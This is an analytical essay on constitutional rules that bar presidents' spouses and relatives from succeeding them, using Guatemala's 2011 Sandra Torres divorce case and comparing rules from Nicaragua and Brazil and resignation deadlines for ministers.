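The Citizens' Registry, the office of the electoral tribunal that registers candidates, refused Torres at the end of June. According to ASIES, the registry cited fraud of law (*fraude de ley*), which means using a legal act that is valid on its face to reach a result that another law forbids. Here the act was the divorce, and the forbidden result was the candidacy of the president's wife.

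Her party replied that this had no legal basis. Jairo Flores, its secretary general, accepted that fraud of law existed as a concept but said that Guatemala's electoral law did not regulate it, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Guatemala, l'ex first lady non può candidarsi* reported on 30 June. He was right about the electoral law, but Article 4 of Guatemala's Law of the Judiciary contains a general anti-avoidance clause. If someone uses one legal text to reach a result that the legal system prohibits, officials can still apply the rule that the person tried to avoid. The registry could therefore treat Torres as ineligible without annulling her divorce from Colom, which would remain valid for every other purpose.

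The party appealed to the five magistrates who head the electoral tribunal. They deliberated for four hours and upheld the refusal by three votes to two, according to the blog post *Another road block for Torres* (2011). Orlando Blanco, the party's campaign manager, called the decision the work of "a very strong conspiracy".

Torres's side then went to the Supreme Court with an *amparo*, a lawsuit that asks a court to protect a constitutional right against a public authority. The judges rejected it by twelve votes to one on Saturday 30 July. Reuters' *Guatemala supreme court crushes Torres presidential bid* (2011) also gives this count.

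The Supreme Court's reason for upholding the refusal is less certain. Luis Archila, the court's president, said Torres could not run because she had been Colom's wife until April, and IPS reported the court's reason as her having been married to him for most of his term. Neither reason depends on why she divorced him. Accounts of the case often attribute a finding of fraud of law to the Supreme Court as well, because the refusal it upheld was based on that finding.

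Torres appealed to the Constitutional Court, which made a final ruling against her on 8 August, five weeks before the election. The IACHR gives this date and the case number 2906-2011 when it cites the judgment.

### What the final ruling decided

Some newspapers reported the final ruling as a finding that Torres had cheated. The Independent's *Divorce 'ploy' costs former Guatemalan first lady her presidential ambition* reported that the court unanimously found the divorce to be a political ploy rather than a genuine separation. LatinNews' *GUATEMALA* (2011) suggested a different ground, that the former couple's relationship still "exists" despite the divorce.

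Other accounts contradict the claim that the court found fraud. *Guatemala high court bars ex-first lady from running for president*, an article by the legal news service JURIST, reports that the judges did not rule on whether the divorce was fraudulent. The court's president, Alejandro Maldonado Aguirre, said that Torres was ineligible because she had been Colom's wife for most of the presidential term. Haering, writing the following month, also read the ruling as barring her even if the divorce was valid. ASIES reported that the court *descartó* fraud of law, which can mean either that it rejected the argument or that it set it aside.

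These three accounts are more convincing than the Independent's because they agree on the main point and two of them come from analysts in Guatemala who focused on what the ruling meant. The Independent may have confused the final judgment with the registry's decision six weeks earlier. The Constitutional Court also said the ban was meant to prevent dynasties and keep candidates on equal terms, which fits a ruling about Torres's position during the term better than one about her motives.

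Whether the judges rejected the fraud argument or set it aside matters to anyone citing the case. Rejecting it would mean finding that this divorce was not a fraud, which would be surprising after Torres's own public explanation. Haering's and JURIST's accounts both support the reading that the judges set the argument aside because they had no need to decide it. Guatemala's highest court therefore neither approved nor condemned the registry's use of fraud of law. The case is instead a precedent for the rule that a divorce late in the term does not free the president's former wife to run.

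### Proving a motive or proving a date

A court can find fraud of law only if the divorce was valid in form, it produced a result that another rule forbids, and the person sought the divorce to reach that result. Divorce papers prove that the divorce was formally valid, but they usually don't show why the person sought it.

The registry had good reason to conclude that Torres had divorced in order to run. She announced her candidacy, filed for divorce within days and told the country that she was divorcing for the people. IPS reported that she still wore her wedding ring in August and that, according to her opponents, she still lived in the presidential residence.

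A more careful couple would leave less evidence. Suppose a president and his wife separate two years before the election. She moves out, and they tell friends that the marriage has failed, without mentioning politics. They divorce a year later, and she announces her candidacy six months after that. They may have planned all of this, but the registry's only evidence would be the timing, and many marriages really do fail during a presidency. Officials could either look for proof in the couple's letters and sleeping arrangements or allow her to run.

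Fraud of law also has a logical difficulty, because it requires a forbidden result and the dispute is about whether the result is forbidden. A minister who wants to run for president can resign seven months before the election, and nobody calls this a fraud on the six-month rule, because the rule is meant to make ministers resign in time. Torres could say that she had done the same thing by ending the status that disqualified her. To answer her, a court has to explain why a divorce does not lift the ban on relatives when a timely resignation lifts the ban on ministers. The best explanation is that the minister really gives up the ministry, while a divorce need not reduce a former wife's influence or her former husband's wish to see her win. But this is an argument about the purpose of article 186(c), and once a court accepts it, a finding of fraud adds little.

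The Constitutional Court's reported ground avoids most of these problems. A judge needs the dates of the president's inauguration, marriage and divorce, and does not have to assess the former wife's feelings for him. Colom took office on 14 January 2008 for a four-year term and was married to Torres until April 2011, so she was the president's wife for about 39 of the term's 48 months.

This makes the ban much harder to evade, because a candidate can't change the fact that she was married to the president during his term. It makes no difference whether she hides her reasons for the divorce, keeps quiet about her plans, moves out of the residence or takes off her ring.

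The word "most" leaves a gap. If a wife divorces the president after eighteen months, she has been married to him for less than half the term, and the reported reasoning does not settle whether she could run. A couple might therefore divorce early and work together as before for the remaining two and a half years. A clause covering anyone married to the president at any time during the term would close this gap, and Brazil already has a judicial rule of that kind. A couple could still divorce before the inauguration, but courts could then apply fraud of law if there was evidence of the plan.

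A test based on dates also disqualifies people who are not evading anything. If a president's wife leaves him because he is violent, divorces him in the third year of his term and joins the opposition, she is as ineligible as Torres was. A court looking for fraud would let her run. Fixed rules usually have this drawback, and here it harms someone who has already suffered from the relationship that disqualifies her. The harm is limited, because in Guatemala the ban lasts only while the president remains the incumbent, but drafters should still consider it when they choose a rule because it is easy to apply.

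### The best case for Torres

The strongest argument for Torres is that even if she divorced in order to run, she had a right to do so, because the constitution barred the president's relatives and she was not one on the day she applied.

The constitution's text supports Torres's case more than most newspaper accounts suggested. Article 186(b), on former presidents, excludes anyone who has held the presidency "at any time" during the term in which the election takes place. Article 186(c), on relatives, contains no such phrase. The clause on ministers sets a six-month limit. The assembly that wrote the constitution plainly knew how to base a ban on someone's past position, and it did so in the clauses before and after the one on relatives, but not in that one. The judges arguably added words the assembly had left out when they barred Torres over a marriage that had ended.

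There is also a general reason to hold judges to the text. Standing for election is a constitutional right, and courts usually read exceptions to rights narrowly. If judges can rely on a disqualification's purpose to extend it to people it does not mention, citizens can't know in advance whether they are eligible, and governments that control the courts can use the same method against their opponents. This danger was plausible in Guatemala, where in 2003 a court had stretched the same article in the opposite direction to let the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt run. Ten years after the Torres case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out its conditions for restricting candidacy, the first of which was that the law must clearly define when the restriction applies.

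Finally, a competent court had granted her divorce, and no higher court had overturned it. Electoral officials have no training in deciding which marriages are real. If they may disregard a divorce, they could arguably also disregard a marriage, an adoption or a birth certificate that looked convenient.

The main objection to Torres's reading is that it would leave the ban on spouses with almost no effect. Any president's wife who wanted to run could get a divorce by agreement a few months before the election and remarry him afterward. The ban would then apply only to wives who preferred to stay married or objected to a sham divorce. Reading an exception narrowly means choosing the more limited of two sensible meanings, and it is not sensible to read the ban in a way that lets a couple avoid it by signing divorce papers.

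The comparison with article 186(b) can also support the opposite conclusion. A president who resigns early is still barred from the next election because he has held power during the term. The ban on relatives exists to support that rule, so it would be strange if the president stayed disqualified for the whole term but his wife could remove her own disqualification simply by divorcing him. The unfair advantage that worried the Constitutional Court had also arisen before the divorce. Torres had spent more than three years at the head of the government's social programmes because she was married to the president, and the voters she had met in that role still knew her after the marriage ended.

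The courts reached the right result given the ban's purpose, but Torres had a serious argument, partly because of how the clause was drafted. The spouse argument deserved to fail even on the text. The divorce argument failed because the judges gave the clause a time limit that the drafters had not written. In 2011 they did this openly and for a good reason, but a candidate should be able to find the time limit in the constitution rather than wait for a judgment five weeks before the vote.

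### The election and Torres's later campaigns

Torres accepted the decision, calling it "a lost battle but not a lost war", as LatinNews reported. Her supporters protested peacefully. Carmen Aída Ibarra of the Pro Justice Movement, a Guatemalan campaign group, told IPS that the judges had upheld the constitutional order.

The ruling left UNE and GANA without a presidential candidate. Registration had closed on 11 July, four weeks before the Constitutional Court's decision, while the party was still fighting for Torres's candidacy. According to ASIES, this was the first time in Guatemala's recent history that a governing party could not field a presidential candidate. Legal disputes over several other candidates also continued, and voters did not have a final list until 23 August.

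The party was largely responsible for this because it chose a candidate whose eligibility was so doubtful. But its supporters also lost their candidate and had no chance to choose another. An earlier deadline for settling eligibility disputes would have allowed the party to replace her.

Torres had been running second, with 17 per cent to Pérez Molina's 40 per cent in a poll that IPS reported in August. According to Haering, support for Manuel Baldizón rose from about 5 per cent to 20 after her exclusion. Baldizón, a former congressman from Colom's party who had founded his own party, reached the run-off on 6 November, and UNE asked its supporters to vote for him. Pérez Molina won with about 54 per cent.

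It is hard to know whether Torres would have done better. Pérez Molina's large lead suggests he would have beaten her, but the run-off against Baldizón was closer than the August polls implied. The ruling did prevent the president's wife from taking over directly from him with the government's programmes behind her.

The ban stopped applying to Torres when Colom left office in January 2012. She could then run whether or not she was divorced, so the divorce had gained her nothing legally. When she stood in September 2015, the incumbent was Maldonado Aguirre, who as president of the Constitutional Court had announced the ruling against her four years earlier. He had become vice-president that May and then replaced Pérez Molina, who resigned over a corruption scandal three days before the election.

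Torres lost the run-off in three elections in a row. In 2015 she won about 33 per cent against Jimmy Morales, a television comedian. She led the first round in 2019 but took 42 per cent in the run-off against Alejandro Giammattei. In 2023 she led the first round again but took 39 per cent in the run-off against Bernardo Arévalo.

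## Covering divorce, separation, death and early resignation

In 2011 Guatemala's judges had to decide whether a late divorce freed the president's wife to run, because the constitution did not mention former relatives. Nicaragua had addressed this problem in 1995 by extending its ban to former in-laws. Brazil's constitution also omits former relatives, so its Supreme Federal Court set a fixed rule based on when a marriage ended, rather than asking in each case why the couple divorced.

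### Nicaragua's clause on former in-laws

Violeta Chamorro became president of Nicaragua in 1990. Antonio Lacayo, the husband of her daughter Cristiana, was her minister of the presidency and hoped to succeed her in 1996. In February 1995 the National Assembly amended the constitution through Law 192, and the new article 147(c) made him ineligible. The article barred the blood relatives, to the fourth degree, of anyone who had been president at any time during the current term. It also barred people who "are or have been" relatives by marriage to the second degree.

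Blood relationships don't end, so the drafters needed the words "or have been" only for relatives by marriage. Those words prevent relatives by marriage from avoiding the ban through divorce. Lacayo was the president's son-in-law, a relative by marriage in the first degree. If he had divorced Cristiana, the clause would still have barred him as a former son-in-law, whether or not the divorce was genuine.

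Lacayo does not seem to have considered divorce. In his memoir, *La difícil transición nicaragüense*, he describes a lunch in early 1996 with the director of the newspaper *La Prensa*, at which he brought up his marriage as a "serious problem". He defended himself by citing his record in government and did not suggest ending the marriage. By then he had left the cabinet to build a party, for which he raised about 1.8 million dollars. In a June 1996 poll, 12 per cent of respondents expected him to be the next president, against 18 per cent for Daniel Ortega and 42 per cent for Arnoldo Alemán. The electoral council then excluded Lacayo under the new clause, and Alemán won in October.

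Lacayo believed, with good evidence, that the assembly had aimed the clause at him. He recounts that Ortega, the Sandinista leader, told him in early 1994 that the restriction on relatives was a demand of the UNO, the coalition that had elected Chamorro and then turned against her government. Ortega said he had agreed to it in return for economic concessions, and offered to reopen the question. Lacayo suspected that Ortega wanted a favour from the government in exchange, and refused to bargain over his own candidacy.

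This account comes from an interested party, but outsiders saw something similar. In *Aproximación a la reforma constitucional de Nicaragua*, Gerpe Landin and Vintró Castells (1996) named the presidency and Lacayo as the main losers from the reform. They also saw a wish for "political purging" in its eligibility rules, although their examples were the rules on residence and nationality. Chamorro refused to publish the reform, so the assembly did. The dispute lasted until June 1995, when Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo arranged a settlement that left the text unchanged.

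A clause can be good even if it has an obvious first target. Lacayo had been central to his mother-in-law's government for five years, and Gerpe Landin and Vintró Castells considered him a good example of the nepotism the reform was meant to stop. The same reform barred presidents from appointing close relatives as ministers or ambassadors. The clause also applied to the families of later presidents, although it did not keep Ortega's wife from becoming co-president.

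Lacayo's complaint about timing is stronger. He thought the assembly meant to apply the clause retroactively, to a marriage and a presidency that had begun before it existed. Strictly speaking, the clause governed a future election, but nothing he could do after February 1995, including resigning or divorcing, would have made him eligible. The assembly could have avoided this objection by applying the clause only from the next presidency, but then Lacayo could have run.

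The clause also has no limit on how long ago the marriage ended, so a man who divorced the president's sister twenty years before the president took office is still barred. Because the clause covers "relatives" without naming spouses, a president's wife could make the same argument that Torres's supporters made in Guatemala. Chamorro was a widow, so nobody had to test that argument in 1996.

### Brazil's rule on marriages that end during the term

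Article 14, paragraph 7, of Brazil's constitution names spouses but not former spouses. Many couples staged separations or divorces to take advantage of this, according to the Brazilian lawyers Souza and Souza in their 2025 article *A flexibilização da inelegibilidade reflexa parental prevista no art. 14, § 7º*.

Portela and Andrade's *Inelegibilidade reflexa por parentesco* lists an October 2008 judgment among the sources of the court's answer. In that case, the former wife of a re-elected mayor wanted to run for the town council. The couple had stopped living together during his first term and legally separated during his second. The Supreme Federal Court held that, for the purposes of the ban, the tie between them lasted until the end of the term. She could run only if he left office six months before the election, and he had not.

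In 2009 the court turned this reasoning into Binding Precedent 18 (*Súmula Vinculante 18*), which all other Brazilian courts must follow. Under this precedent, the end of a marriage during the officeholder's term does not remove the ineligibility.

Under this rule, as in the Guatemalan judgment, only the dates matter. In 2012 Mônica Cristine Mendes de Sousa wanted to run for mayor of São João do Paraíso, in Minas Gerais. Her former husband had just served two terms there, and they had divorced during the second. The Superior Electoral Court refused her registration and called the supposed absence of fraud "irrelevant". A regional court ruled the same way in 2020 in the case of a council candidate in Upanema, in Rio Grande do Norte.

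The rule works together with Brazil's term limit, which allows presidents, governors and mayors two consecutive terms. When applying that limit, the courts count a family's terms as if one person had served them. A mayor's wife can succeed him after his first term if he leaves office at least six months before the election, but her term counts as the family's second, so neither of them can run for the next one. Most of the difficult Brazilian cases are therefore disputes about whether a candidate would be starting the family's third term in a row.

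### Couples who separated before they divorced

Maria Edina Alves Fontes was married to the mayor of Lago do Junco, in Maranhão, who served from 2013 to 2020. They separated in 2016, during his first term, but did not divorce until January 2020, during his second. She ran for mayor that year. Binding Precedent 18 would have barred her if the marriage was treated as ending with the divorce, but the Superior Electoral Court let her run. It held that she had proved the separation and that nothing suggested fraud, and concluded that the couple had not been together at any time in his second term.

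A challenger took the case to the Supreme Federal Court (RE 1354729). In the Ministério Público Federal's *Parecer ARESV/PGR Nº 420316/2021* (2021), the prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, asked the judges to reverse the decision and proposed a general rule that a divorce during the term never lifts the ban, even if the couple had separated before the term began.

Aras had the better argument on precedent. The woman in the 2008 case had also separated from her husband in his first term and formalised the separation in his second, and she lost. Portela and Andrade likewise read Binding Precedent 18 as making an earlier separation insufficient. An adviser to a candidate in this position would need to check how the Supreme Federal Court disposed of the appeal before relying on the electoral court's ruling.

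Many couples live apart for years before they deal with the paperwork, so the strict rule can bar a woman who left the mayor before his second term and had no part in it. But no certificate records this kind of separation. If the courts accept it, a couple planning a sham divorce can claim to have parted years earlier and find friends to confirm it. Officials then have to investigate when the couple stopped living together, which the fixed rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

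A drafter could reduce the harm by accepting only separations that the couple put on record before the term began, for example by filing for divorce or signing a declaration before a notary. A couple could not then invent a separation afterwards, though Fontes might still have lost under such a rule.

### When the officeholder dies

Read literally, Binding Precedent 18 would keep a mayor's widow off the ballot, because death also ends a marriage. The full Supreme Federal Court rejected that reading in 2014, in a case from the state of Paraíba. A mayor there had died in September 2007, during his first term, and his vice-mayor had taken over. The widow ran against the vice-mayor in 2008 and won, formed a new family, and won again in 2012. Her opponents said her second term was the family's third in a row. The court let her keep the office because the precedent was meant to stop sham separations,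 not to cover marriages ended by death.

In 2019 a panel of the same court took the opposite approach. Ana Grasiella Moreira Figueiredo Magalhães argued that her father-in-law's death in office, and the vice-mayor's succession, had broken the family's hold on power. The panel unanimously ruled against her. It held that judges should apply objective criteria and look only at the family tie, regardless of anything that happened after the first relative took office, including a separation or a death.

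The Superior Electoral Court had to choose between these rulings in the case of Mário Roque, which Portela and Andrade describe. Roque won the 2012 election for mayor of Paranaguá, a port city in Paraná, but he was already ill and died on 1 July 2013, six months into his term. The vice-mayor, Edison Kersten, governed for the remaining three and a half years. According to Roque's son Marcelo, Kersten gave about sixty posts to people from the rival camp. Marcelo won the 2016 election and ran again in 2020.

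Marcelo's opponents counted three family terms: his father's from 2013, his own from 2017 and another from 2021. They argued that his father's death did not end the family relationship, and they cited Marcelo's public messages about continuing his father's work. Marcelo replied that his father had been too ill to govern, and that the town hall under Kersten had worked against the family. A local judge refused Marcelo's registration after finding that his father had signed appointments and other official acts.

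The regional court reversed that decision, and in November 2021 a majority of the Superior Electoral Court agreed that Marcelo could run. The majority followed the 2014 ruling because it came from the full Supreme Federal Court and bound other courts, while the 2019 ruling came from a panel. An opponent had argued that death should have the same effect as resignation, since both end the mayor's term for good. The court answered that resignation, unlike death, is voluntary.

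Letting relatives run after an incumbent dies is reasonable if the aim is to prevent evasion or rule by proxy, because incumbents won't die to make a relative eligible and can't direct a successor after death. But it does little to prevent dynasties. Luis Somoza took over in Nicaragua because his father had died, and the family stayed in power.

In 2017 the electoral court applied the exception even though the family still had an ally in office. It allowed a widow to run for mayor after the vice-mayor, her ally, had replaced her husband, so the people running the town hall had good reason to help her. In Paranaguá, Kersten's years in office had at least interrupted the family's control. A drafter who wants to stop dynasties could keep the ban in force until the end of the dead officeholder's term, and one worried only about proxies could exempt deaths. Either choice is better than leaving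 judges to infer the rule, since Brazil's judges reached opposite results from the same words in 2014 and 2019.

Under Brazil's civil code, a stepson is still legally related to his stepmother after his father dies, whereas in Guatemala all kinship by marriage ends with the marriage. In 2020 a man in Maranhão wanted to run for vice-mayor on a ticket opposed to his stepmother, the mayor. He was within the degrees of kinship that the constitution bars, but the electoral court let him run because he opposed her and his father had died before her party first chose her as a candidate. Drafters of a ban need to check the local civil code, because it may decide who is still a relative after a death or a divorce.

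### Partners who never married

Brazil's courts read "spouse" broadly. According to Portela and Andrade, it covers people who had only a religious wedding, couples in a stable union, couples who live together but are not free to marry, and same-sex couples, whom the electoral court included in the Viseu case of 2004. That same year, the court was asked whether a councillor who was dating the mayor could run for mayor. It replied that she could, because dating is not a stable union and the court would not add to the constitution's list.

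A stable union can begin and end without any document. If a mayor and his partner keep separate addresses, she can say they are only dating, and if they have plainly lived together, she can say the union ended before his term began. Binding Precedent 18 is easy to apply to a divorce because a court records the date, but for an unmarried couple a judge has to decide whether there was a union and, if so, when it ended.

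The electoral court has faced similar questions about children an officeholder raised but never adopted. Lawyers look at whether the officeholder treated the child as his own, whether the child uses the family name, and whether the public regards them as parent and child. These are sensible signs of a real bond, but they are harder to check than a birth certificate, and a family that expects a dispute can arrange some of them.

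### A former spouse with a new family

Souza and Souza argue that Binding Precedent 18 is too harsh on former spouses who no longer have ties to the officeholder. In their view, the ban applies to whoever is currently the officeholder's spouse, so if a mayor remarries, his new wife becomes ineligible and his former wife should be free to run. They propose letting a former spouse run if the couple divorced at least six months before the election, the former spouse has completely left the administration, either of them has remarried or entered a new stable union, and the former spouse runs for a rival political group.

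They rely partly on the case of the Paraíba widow, who had formed a new family, but the court's own summary gives the husband's death as the basis for that ruling. A 2022 case from Marechal Deodoro, in Alagoas, supports them better. A brother had succeeded his sister in office without her support, and the town hall had worked for his opponents. The Superior Electoral Court held that the ban did not apply to relatives who were political adversaries in the same town. It had been stricter in 2020, when Justice Luis Felipe Salomão wrote that, as a rule, judges should not consider whether the relatives were opponents.

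The proposal would have kept Sandra Torres off the ballot, because she divorced too late and was the governing party's candidate. It would let a woman run if she had left the mayor early in his term, remarried and joined the opposition, which is fairer than barring her under Binding Precedent 18.

Its weak point is that it requires a rival group. In a small town, an ambitious couple can find a second party willing to lend its name, and judges would have to decide whether the rivalry was real. The new marriage is harder to fake, because the couple would need a third person to take part. The six-month limit, however, comes too late to remove an unfair advantage. A wife who divorced her husband seven months before the election would have been married to him for more than three years of his term. Requiring the divorce to come in the first year of the term would remove most of that advantage and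 still help people whose marriages ended early.

Souza and Souza also say that judges had no power to extend the ban to former spouses, because the American Convention lists the only permitted grounds for restricting candidacy. The Inter-American Court rejected that reading of the Convention in 2021, but it required restrictions to have a clear legal basis, which is a good reason to put any rule on former spouses in the constitution.

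### Resigning so that a relative can run

An incumbent can also try to make relatives eligible by leaving office early. How well this works depends on the period the ban covers. Under Honduras's one-year limit, a president who resigned thirteen months before the election would free his wife to run. Resigning was useless under Nicaragua's 1995 clause, which covered the whole current term.

Brazil allows the resignation but limits what the family gains. A mayor in his first term can resign six months before the October election, after a little over three years in office, and his wife can then run to replace him. If she wins, she serves the family's second term, which he could have sought himself. If he resigns in his second term, she still can't run for mayor, because he could not have run either. A country that never allows consecutive terms could adopt the same principle, so that no resignation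 would free a relative to run for the next term.

The principle applies to the same office. In 2003 the Superior Electoral Court held that relatives may seek a different office in the territory if the incumbent resigns six months before the election. A mayor near the end of his last term can therefore resign a few months early so that his son can run for the town council.

Portela and Andrade quote a Brazilian writer on electoral law, Volgane Carvalho, who finds these rules illogical. A mayor seeking re-election can stay in office and campaign with its prestige, but he has to resign if his wife runs instead. Carvalho is right that the danger of misused public money is at least as great when the mayor is the candidate. The inconsistency comes from a 1997 amendment, which allowed re-election without requiring the incumbent to step down. The inconsistency is a better argument for making incumbents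 resign before they run again than for letting them stay in office while their wives run.

Six months may also be too short to end the advantage. The vice-mayor who takes over was usually elected on the same ticket, and the same staff stay on. A longer period would help a little, but the limit on the family's total terms is the Brazilian rule's main protection.

### Asking why the couple divorced

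An intent test avoids most of these complications because it depends only on whether the couple divorced to get around the ban. Guatemala's Citizens' Registry applied one to Torres. It exempts people who divorced for ordinary reasons, but it catches a sham divorce only if someone can prove the purpose.

A legislature could make proof easier by presuming that any divorce during the term was a sham unless the candidate showed otherwise. That would catch more of the couples who hide a sham carefully, but it would force candidates to expose the worst parts of a failed marriage to election officials and opponents.

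Intent is more useful as an exception to a fixed rule, as a case from São Miguel dos Milagres, in Alagoas, shows. In 2020 a father wanted to run there for vice-mayor and his son for mayor. The serving vice-mayor was the father's daughter, but the two were well-known political enemies. Brazil's ban also covers the relatives of anyone who stands in for a mayor in the last six months before the election, and the vice-mayor did so when the mayor took ten days' sick leave. Read literally, the ban made her father and brother ineligible.

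The mayor's illness was invented. The medical certificate for his leave cited diabetes, but the attached tests were of his skull and ears. A search of the clinic found no file in his name, and he had signed official documents while supposedly ill. The Superior Electoral Court unanimously allowed the father and son to run, and they kept the posts they had won.

In this case, the two candidates' rivals had used the ban against them, and a strict reading would have rewarded the rivals. Fixed rules can be abused this way because anyone who can create the relevant fact can also choose when it occurs. The court needed evidence of intent only because somebody had manufactured the facts, and it did not have to examine anybody's marriage.

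### Four couples under three rules

In an invented country, presidents serve one four-year term and can't be re-elected. In four cases, a president's former wife wants to run in the election at the end of his term.

Ana divorces the president in his fourth year in office, a week after announcing her candidacy, and tells reporters she is doing it in order to run. Beatriz and her husband plan their divorce in secret. She moves out in his second year, they divorce in the third, and they still make political decisions together. Clara divorces her husband in his third year after discovering that he has a second family, and joins the opposition. Elena divorced her husband twenty years before he became president, and they have not spoken since.

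The table applies three rules. The first is Nicaragua's wording, read as if it also named spouses. The second is Brazil's rule, applied according to the date of the divorce. The third is an intent test, which requires officials to prove that the divorce was a sham.

| Former wife | Was the divorce a sham? | Nicaragua's "are or have been" | Brazil's Binding Precedent 18 | Intent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
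| Ana | Yes | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Beatriz | Yes | Barred | Barred | Can run |
| Clara | No | Barred | Barred | Can run |
| Elena | No | Barred | Can run | Can run |
| **Sham divorces missed** | | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Real divorces wrongly caught** | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Brazil's rule works better than Nicaragua's for these couples, because it blocks both shams and lets Elena run. Nicaragua's wording would work better only against a couple who divorced before the inauguration. They could escape Brazil's rule by then living apart, or appearing to, but otherwise a court could find that they were in a stable union.

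The choice between Brazil's rule and the intent test is harder. Each gives one wrong result here, but the intent test's result for Clara depends on what officials can find out. If they know only that a president's wife divorced him in his third year and later ran for his office, her case looks the same as Beatriz's. They must then bar both women or neither, and either choice is wrong for one of them. Clara can show that her case is different by making her husband's second family public, but she may not want to do that for her children's sake.

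Couples would also adapt to the intent test. If Ana kept quiet and divorced a year earlier, the test would miss both shams, but Brazil's rule would still catch them.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. If officials miss Beatriz, the president may keep governing through her for four years. If they wrongly bar Clara, she loses one election and her supporters lose their candidate, a real but smaller and shorter harm. This favours the fixed rule for presidents. The answer is less clear for mayors. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, so a rule for mayors' families will bar many more people whose divorces are genuine, and a proxy mayor does less damage than a proxy president. This may be why Brazilian judges keep making exceptions in municipal cases.

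For a presidency, the best of these techniques is to write Brazil's rule into the constitution and have it apply from an earlier date. The clause could bar anyone who was the president's spouse or registered partner at any time since the president registered as a candidate for the current term. Clara would still be barred, but Elena could run, and a couple planning a sham divorce would have to divorce before they knew whether he would win.

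## Reaching allies who are not relatives

Even a ban that covers spouses, in-laws and former spouses lets a president back a minister or an old friend. René Schick became president of Nicaragua this way, between two Somoza brothers. To prevent this, drafters need to define an ally by some fact that officials can check before an election, as they can check kinship with a birth certificate.

### Why a rule can name a cousin but not a friend

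Kinship is recorded in a public register and usually dates from long before the campaign. A candidate's behaviour doesn't change it, and two officials who read the same certificates will agree on whether the candidate is a relative.

No document proves loyalty, and loyalty is a matter of degree. A finance minister may agree with the president about taxes, disagree about the courts, and break with him a month after succeeding him. Allies can also hide their alliance. If the law barred a president's friends from succeeding him, his preferred successor would have good reason to stage a quarrel with him.

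Political parties also exist to form alliances. People who agree on a programme join together so that one of them can continue it when another leaves office, and a president who campaigns for a colleague is usually doing what the party's voters expect.

The danger is a successor who will take the incumbent's orders after the election, and nobody can know which allies would do so when candidates register. Anastasio Somoza García knew Leonardo Argüello far better than any electoral court could have, yet Argüello, his chosen successor, defied him within a month of taking office.

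### Counting faithful agents

Researchers who study these cases afterwards have the same difficulty. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues surveyed countries that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000. They identified 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's last permitted term ran out, and wrote a memo on each country from news reports and earlier scholarship. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which relied mainly on amending the constitution.

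Another method is the "faithful agent" strategy, in which the outgoing president picks a successor he expects to control. Because most presidents endorse somebody, the study that uses this term counted a case only if there was a "widespread sense in the country" that the successor was especially easy to control, for example because of inexperience or a close family tie to the president.

The strategy was uncommon and usually failed. The article's summary table lists six attempts with a 33 per cent success rate, but its detailed discussion describes five attempts, two of them successful. Amendments succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

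Russia is the clearest success. Vladimir Putin had served the two consecutive terms the constitution allowed, so in 2008 he backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never held elected office, and became prime minister himself. He kept control of the government and returned to the presidency in 2012. The other success is Azerbaijan, where President Heydar Aliyev's son Ilham took over in October 2003 after a fraudulent election. But Heydar was already seriously ill and died that December, so he had almost no time to govern through his son, as Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the case better evidence of dynastic succession than of rule by proxy.

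In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta, a political novice in his early forties, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior figures in the ruling party resented being passed over, joined the opposition and helped defeat Kenyatta. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's party turned against him when he tried to make his wife Grace his successor. In Guatemala, the courts kept Sandra Torres off the ballot.

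Versteeg and colleagues argue that the strategy is difficult because a successor may stop obeying once in power, and because an obvious puppet provokes a backlash. Argüello did stop obeying, but disobedience does not explain these three failures, since none of the chosen successors reached office. The backlash explanation fits Kenya and Zimbabwe better.

The way the survey selected cases may also partly explain the low success rate. If a president quietly arranged to control an experienced minister whom the public thought independent, the case would not count. The survey therefore captures clumsy attempts better than discreet ones, and drafters should not conclude from it that proxies rarely work.

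The law stopped only one of the five, Torres. Yet the article names Colombia's Constitutional Court as the only court that has halted an attempt, which is hard to reconcile with its account of Guatemala. Guatemala's judges had a list of relatives to apply, but a Kenyan judge who wanted to exclude Kenyatta for being too easily guided would have had no such list.

### Making officials resign before they run

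Many constitutions restrict who can run for president based on the posts people hold, because a law cannot specify who is loyal to the incumbent. Nicaragua's 1995 reform, which also made President Chamorro's son-in-law ineligible, is a detailed example. Under article 147, the vice-president had to resign at least twelve months before the election to run for president. The same rule applied to the president of the National Assembly, ministers and their deputies, Supreme Court judges, electoral magistrates, the heads of the audit and prosecution services, and mayors.

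Such a resignation deadline is a fixed rule, because election officials need only compare the date of a resignation with the date of the election. It is also much less restrictive than a ban on relatives, because an officeholder can become eligible by resigning, which a relative cannot do.

The main purpose of requiring ministers to resign before running for president is fairness. A minister who leaves a year before the election has to campaign without the ministry's cars, staff and ribbon-cuttings. The requirement does little to prevent rule by proxy, because the minister can remain the president's friend after resigning, and the president can give the vacant ministry to another friend who will use it to help the first.

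Enrique Bolaños, Nicaragua's vice-president under Arnoldo Alemán, resigned in October 2000, a year before the election, as the rule required, and won the presidency in November 2001. He then supported Alemán's prosecution for corruption, and a judge sentenced Alemán to twenty years. A ban on allies would have excluded Bolaños, who did most to hold Alemán to account.

Costa Rica also sets a twelve-month deadline for vice-presidents, ministers and the directors of autonomous state institutions. Guatemala and Honduras require ministers to leave office only six months before the election. The shorter period can make a large difference if parties choose their candidates early. Honduras held its primaries in March 2025 and its general election that November, so Rixi Moncada could win her party's nomination while she was still minister of defence and resign afterwards. A twelve-month deadline would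 have forced her to resign before she knew whether she would win the primary.

A longer deadline also has drawbacks. The government loses experienced ministers a year before its term ends, and a minister without savings may not be able to afford a year out of work. The president also has to choose an heir earlier, which gives the heir more time to become known but also gives rivals more time to organise against the choice.

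The list of posts is harder to draft. A president can give a favourite a post that the list omits, such as private secretary or ambassador, or no post at all. Torres ran Guatemala's social programmes without an appointment, so the six-month rule for ministers did not apply to her. A clause could cover anyone who performed a minister's functions during the period, appointed or not. That would include someone like Torres, but officials would have to decide what a minister's functions are, which would make the clause partly an open standard.

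### Costa Rica's 2026 election

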